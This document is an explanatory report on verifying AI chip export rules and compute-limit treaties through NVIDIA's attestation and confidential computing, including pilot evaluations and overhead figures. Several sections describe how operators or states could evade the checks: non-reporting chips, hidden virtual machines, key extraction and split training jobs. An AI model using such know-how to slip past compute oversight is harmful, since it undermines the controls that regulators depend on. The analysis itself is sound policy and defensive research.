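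The Chip Security Act is not yet law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach it and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Scott agreed to the addition on 3 December, giving the sponsors the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December the text of the defence package was due within days. The final wording may differ from the March version.

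Huang testified to Scott's committee on the same day, after a closed-door hearing on 1 December. Senators questioned him about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under US investigation for smuggling GPUs into China, and about his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the committee that NVIDIA had developed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone. He said he believed NVIDIA had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought was diverting them to China. A day later, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's export compliance framework calls for verifiable chip identities and locations. The bill that NVIDIA's trade association opposed in March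 has a similar aim.

### Chips that never report

A smuggled chip can run without Fleet Intelligence. If nobody enrols it, the service has no record of it and raises no alarm. NVIDIA could compare the enrolled chips with its sales records to find the chips that aren't reporting, but this wouldn't show where they are. A missing chip could be in China, in a warehouse, or in a customer's data centre that doesn't run the agent.

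An operator can just as easily stop an enrolled chip from sending data to NVIDIA, either by stopping the agent with one command or by unenrolling the server with another. Unenrolling isn't suspicious in itself, because the manual recommends it when an operator retires a machine. A power cut or a network fault also stops the reports.

If a GPU passes its daily check on Monday and doesn't answer on Tuesday, an investigator knows roughly when it stopped reporting and which customer had enrolled it. To find out where it went, someone has to visit the site or ask the customer to reconnect it. The records become much more useful if a contract or law requires customers to explain missing chips by a deadline and BIS has enough inspectors to follow up.

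## Proposals to verify rules on AI training

Unlike export rules, which concern where a chip is and who uses it, rules on AI training concern what it computes. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as an addition). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own reports, with no independent technical way to check the figures. Several researchers have proposed using attestation to provide such a check, often for a treaty between rival states.

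### How a confidential check would work

A developer won't hand its training data to a regulator, let alone a rival government. The proposed solution is to run a program in a TEE that checks the data and releases only the result. For example, a developer might have promised not to train on certain documents about making pathogens, while the regulator wants to keep its list of those documents secret.

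The developer and the regulator first agree on a program that compares the training data with the list. Both read the source code, build the program and compute its measurement. The developer then commits to its data by giving the regulator a hash of the files. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but changing any file later would produce a different hash.

One side then starts the program in a TEE. Each side sends a nonce, checks the attestation and compares the measurement with its own. If these checks pass, the developer sends in the data and the regulator sends in the list, both encrypted. The program hashes the files, stops if the result differs from the commitment, and otherwise makes the comparison. It returns a signed answer, such as "no matches", with the hash of the data it checked.

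NRAS has a role here only if the check needs a GPU. A text comparison could run on a CPU, but testing a trained model for dangerous abilities would normally need a GPU, and NRAS could confirm that the GPU was genuine. Ansari lists other facts such a check might establish, including that a training run stayed under a compute limit.

A developer could still commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one. One way to prevent this is to run the training itself in a TEE, with software that records what goes in. Alternatively, the developer could save snapshots of the weights during training and commit to their hashes. The verifier then picks a few segments and replays them on a computer that both sides trust, to check whether the committed data leads from one snapshot to the next. Replay needs far fewer confidential GPUs, but Ansari rates both methods as still needing research.

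The hashes also have to cover everything that matters. Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a careless scheme could give two very different models the same hash, even if no one breaks the hash function.

### Two trials with finished models

The nearest trial of this method tested a finished model, not a training run. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Each side reviewed and approved the code, which then ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. NRAS and Microsoft's attestation service verified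 the machine.

Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of the 28-minute process. The participants spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it, even though they were all on the same call. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but it didn't include large models, real secrets or any attempt to hide the model's architecture, and it didn't test any claim about training.

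*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 in which Google did not see the prompts and the evaluators did not see the weights. The first test used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, which had never run them on any model, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing group, judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

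Google also wanted to keep some of its code secret. The researchers proposed letting hidden code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. But rewriting Gemini's software to fit the list was too much work for the project, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of the code. AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the company whose model was being tested also vouched for the test machine. A rival government would be much less likely to accept either compromise.

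### What four proposals rely on

Two of the most detailed proposals date from July 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the think tank RAND, considers rules on computing that uses thousands of chips for months. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines several kinds of treaty. The post on TEEs gives the personal views of Gloria Z, who wrote it during a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ansari, at the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility. None of the four bases its argument on NRAS itself.

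| Proposal | What it relies on | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Confidential computing in general, as part of one of six layers of verification | Technical layers can probably be evaded until research advances |
| Harack and colleagues | Attestation in general, with purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified | Not possible today for data-centre rules, but likely after five years of serious effort |
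| Gloria Z | Commercial confidential computing from several vendors, including NVIDIA | No settled way to account for all computing |
| Ansari | NVIDIA's confidential computing on the H100, as the most relevant existing base | "Requires R&D": plausible, but without a working prototype |

Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chip could give the clearest view of what it does, but also see severe problems, such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust. They therefore also propose devices that record network traffic or power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a flaw in NVIDIA's attestation would not make the whole scheme fail.

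Harack and colleagues assume harsher conditions, in which developers can split training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs. Verification would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

Gloria Z has more confidence in existing products. Companies sell private AI services that run in confidential virtual machines, and their customers want proof that the software matches the company's description. Treaty inspectors could reuse much of the work behind that proof. The argument is good for software, because customers and inspectors both need code that outsiders can inspect and rebuild. It is weaker for hardware, because a company gains little from making its product withstand a hostile state, as Gloria Z acknowledges.

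### A limit of 10^26 operations

Suppose a treaty limits any training run to 10^26 operations. A developer presents valid NRAS tokens for 100,000 GPUs, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. Together the GPUs can do 10^20 operations a second, so they could reach the limit in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, at full speed.

Chips often run below their rated speed during training. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight Blackwell B200 GPUs with confidential computing on, at about 5.5 × 10^14 operations a second per GPU. At that speed, 100,000 GPUs would take about 21 days to reach the limit.

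The inventory of attested chips gives only an upper bound on training compute. Over 90 days, the developer in this example could have done 7.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly eight times the limit. But the tokens don't describe the workload, so they can't show how much of this capacity the developer used for training.

A small inventory is more informative. If the developer had only 1,000 of these GPUs, reaching 10^26 operations would take more than three years at full speed. An inspector could rule out a violation in the first year without knowing what the chips were doing. In both cases the ceiling holds only if the developer used no other chips.

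Attestation is better suited to checking a limit on computing speed than a limit on total operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement can set its threshold in either total operations or operations per second. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on clusters that had fast networking and exceeded 10^20 operations per second, the same as the capacity in this example. A complete list of genuine chips and their models would provide most of the information needed to check such a rule.

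To enforce a limit on total operations, the verifier also needs to know how many operations the chips performed. The H100 already has counters that could help, but Ansari considers them weak against cheating because firmware interfaces can access them and NVIDIA built them for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years for chips with them to become widespread. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing disables the GPU's profiling tools and restricts its fine-grained timers to stop them leaking protected data, so a trustworthy counter would need a way to report a total without leaking anything else.

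The verifier also has to know which operations belong to the same model. Ansari cites an analysis in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. To add up the jobs, the verifier has to know that each one started from the weights the previous one saved. Composite attestation can identify the program, as it does for key release, but the evidence would also have to include hashes of the weights each job starts from and saves.

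Finally, the inventory has to be complete, especially if the limit is low. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden capacity would take more than 30 years to reach a limit of 10^26 operations, but only roughly 100 days to reach the stricter limit of 10^24 in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

### Hidden chips and physical control

Attestation can't find a chip that nobody submits for checking. Supporters of verification would look for such chips through means such as intelligence, whistleblowers and a registry that tracks each chip from the factory. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips as of 2023, so a registry is feasible, and inspectors could match its entries to the identifiers in NRAS tokens. This approach would work better for new chips than for those already sold, and inspectors could miss small sites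 that train a model together over the internet. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, though it's unclear whether the method can work for the largest models.

An operator could also hide work on declared machines. Gloria Z points out that a server's operator can start a second confidential virtual machine that nobody monitors, while the first keeps passing every check. NVIDIA's confidential containers design assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine, so the hidden one would need GPUs that the first wasn't using. But the operator could pass a check and then reassign the GPUs. Surprise checks would make this riskier. For example, a verifier could demand a quick calculation with the weights that should be in a GPU's memory. If the operator had loaded another model, the answer would come too late.

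Physical control of the hardware is a bigger problem under a treaty than in the cloud, because the party being checked owns the building and may have a government's help. Gloria Z calls extracting keys from the hardware "relatively low-hanging fruit" in this situation.

Ansari replies that such attacks don't scale, because even a state could not economically open and probe thousands of chips. A treaty could also require only that hardware show evidence of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of cheating without making it impossible. The argument about scale is persuasive for the inventory, since each chip has its own key and faking 10,000 chips would mean extracting 10,000 keys. It is much less persuasive for the confidential check, where one compromised machine could sign a false "no matches" for an entire dataset.

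The checking program should therefore run on a machine that the developer doesn't control. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, and Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides guard. Either option would mean protecting far less hardware than a developer's full data centre contains.

### Relying on NVIDIA as the verifier

With NRAS, NVIDIA issues the verdict, publishes the reference values and certifies the identity keys. Governments could most easily replace NVIDIA in issuing the verdict, because each could run the company's open-source verifier itself.

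Reference values are harder to replace because the firmware is closed. A government could keep its own list and reject new firmware until its experts had reviewed it, but the experts would be approving a hash without knowing what the code does.

The identity keys are the hardest part. Gloria Z notes that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. NVIDIA could also revoke the certificates of a country's chips, which would make them fail the check even if the country had followed every rule. A treaty partner could object even if NVIDIA intended none of this, since the US government could pressure the company.

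Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their system protects users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Assuming they won't is reasonable for most business customers. In a treaty between the US and China, however, China would have to trust that an American data-centre operator and an American chip maker would not cooperate against it, even if their government asked them to. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

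Open hardware designs would reduce this dependence. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security-critical parts of a chip, and some are already in commercial products. Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, though. This could be checked by comparing a scan of the finished chip with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list that among the problems that still need research.

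Verifiers could also collect evidence outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes obtaining evidence of computing from the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides have to trust. The evidence is raw, so verifiers would still need other methods to decide whether the work was accurately declared and allowed. But this avoids the hardest part of depending on NVIDIA, and some monitoring devices could be added to existing data centres.

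### Scale and cost

NVIDIA supports confidential computing across up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, with encryption on the links between them, and multi-GPU support also works on later Hopper systems. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test that ran a 744-billion-parameter model on eight H200s. For the next generation, NVIDIA presents a whole Vera Rubin rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as one protected domain. Ansari's taxonomy (April 2026) is therefore out of date in stating that current GPU confidential computing implementations "do not yet support multi-GPU workloads". That statement comes from an earlier paper and describes the Hopper generation. The taxonomy also concludes that TEEs suit checks on a single GPU better than full training runs.

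A large training run still needs far more than one rack. The 100,000 GPUs in the example would fill 12,500 eight-GPU servers or about 1,400 Vera Rubin racks, and the machines would have to exchange data throughout the run. On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential computing stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data moving between servers has to pass through the CPUs. They didn't measure how much this slows training. They expect the detour to become unnecessary once hardware supports a new standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines. Ansari's conclusion about full training runs therefore still holds, although the original reason no longer does.

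Within one server, the protection causes a moderate slowdown. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, compared the same eight B200s with the protection on and off. The protection reduced a finished model's throughput by about 1–3% with well-configured software, but by 30–40% with some standard setups. Training took 11–13% longer in a common 16-bit number format and 24% longer in an 8-bit format. Nearly all of the training slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. If the 16-bit figures held for the whole cluster, the developer would lose the output of roughly 10,000 of its 100,000 GPUs. The detour between servers could make the loss larger.

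Checks that look inside a model can have higher overhead. In the H200 test, confidential computing added 33–38% when auditors used software that copies out the model's internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil provided the platform, attribute most of this to the software sending work to the GPU in many small steps, each of which must cross the encrypted link. The overhead matters little for an occasional audit. Replay would also limit it, because the developer could train at normal speed and only the segments the verifier picked would need to run on confidential machines.
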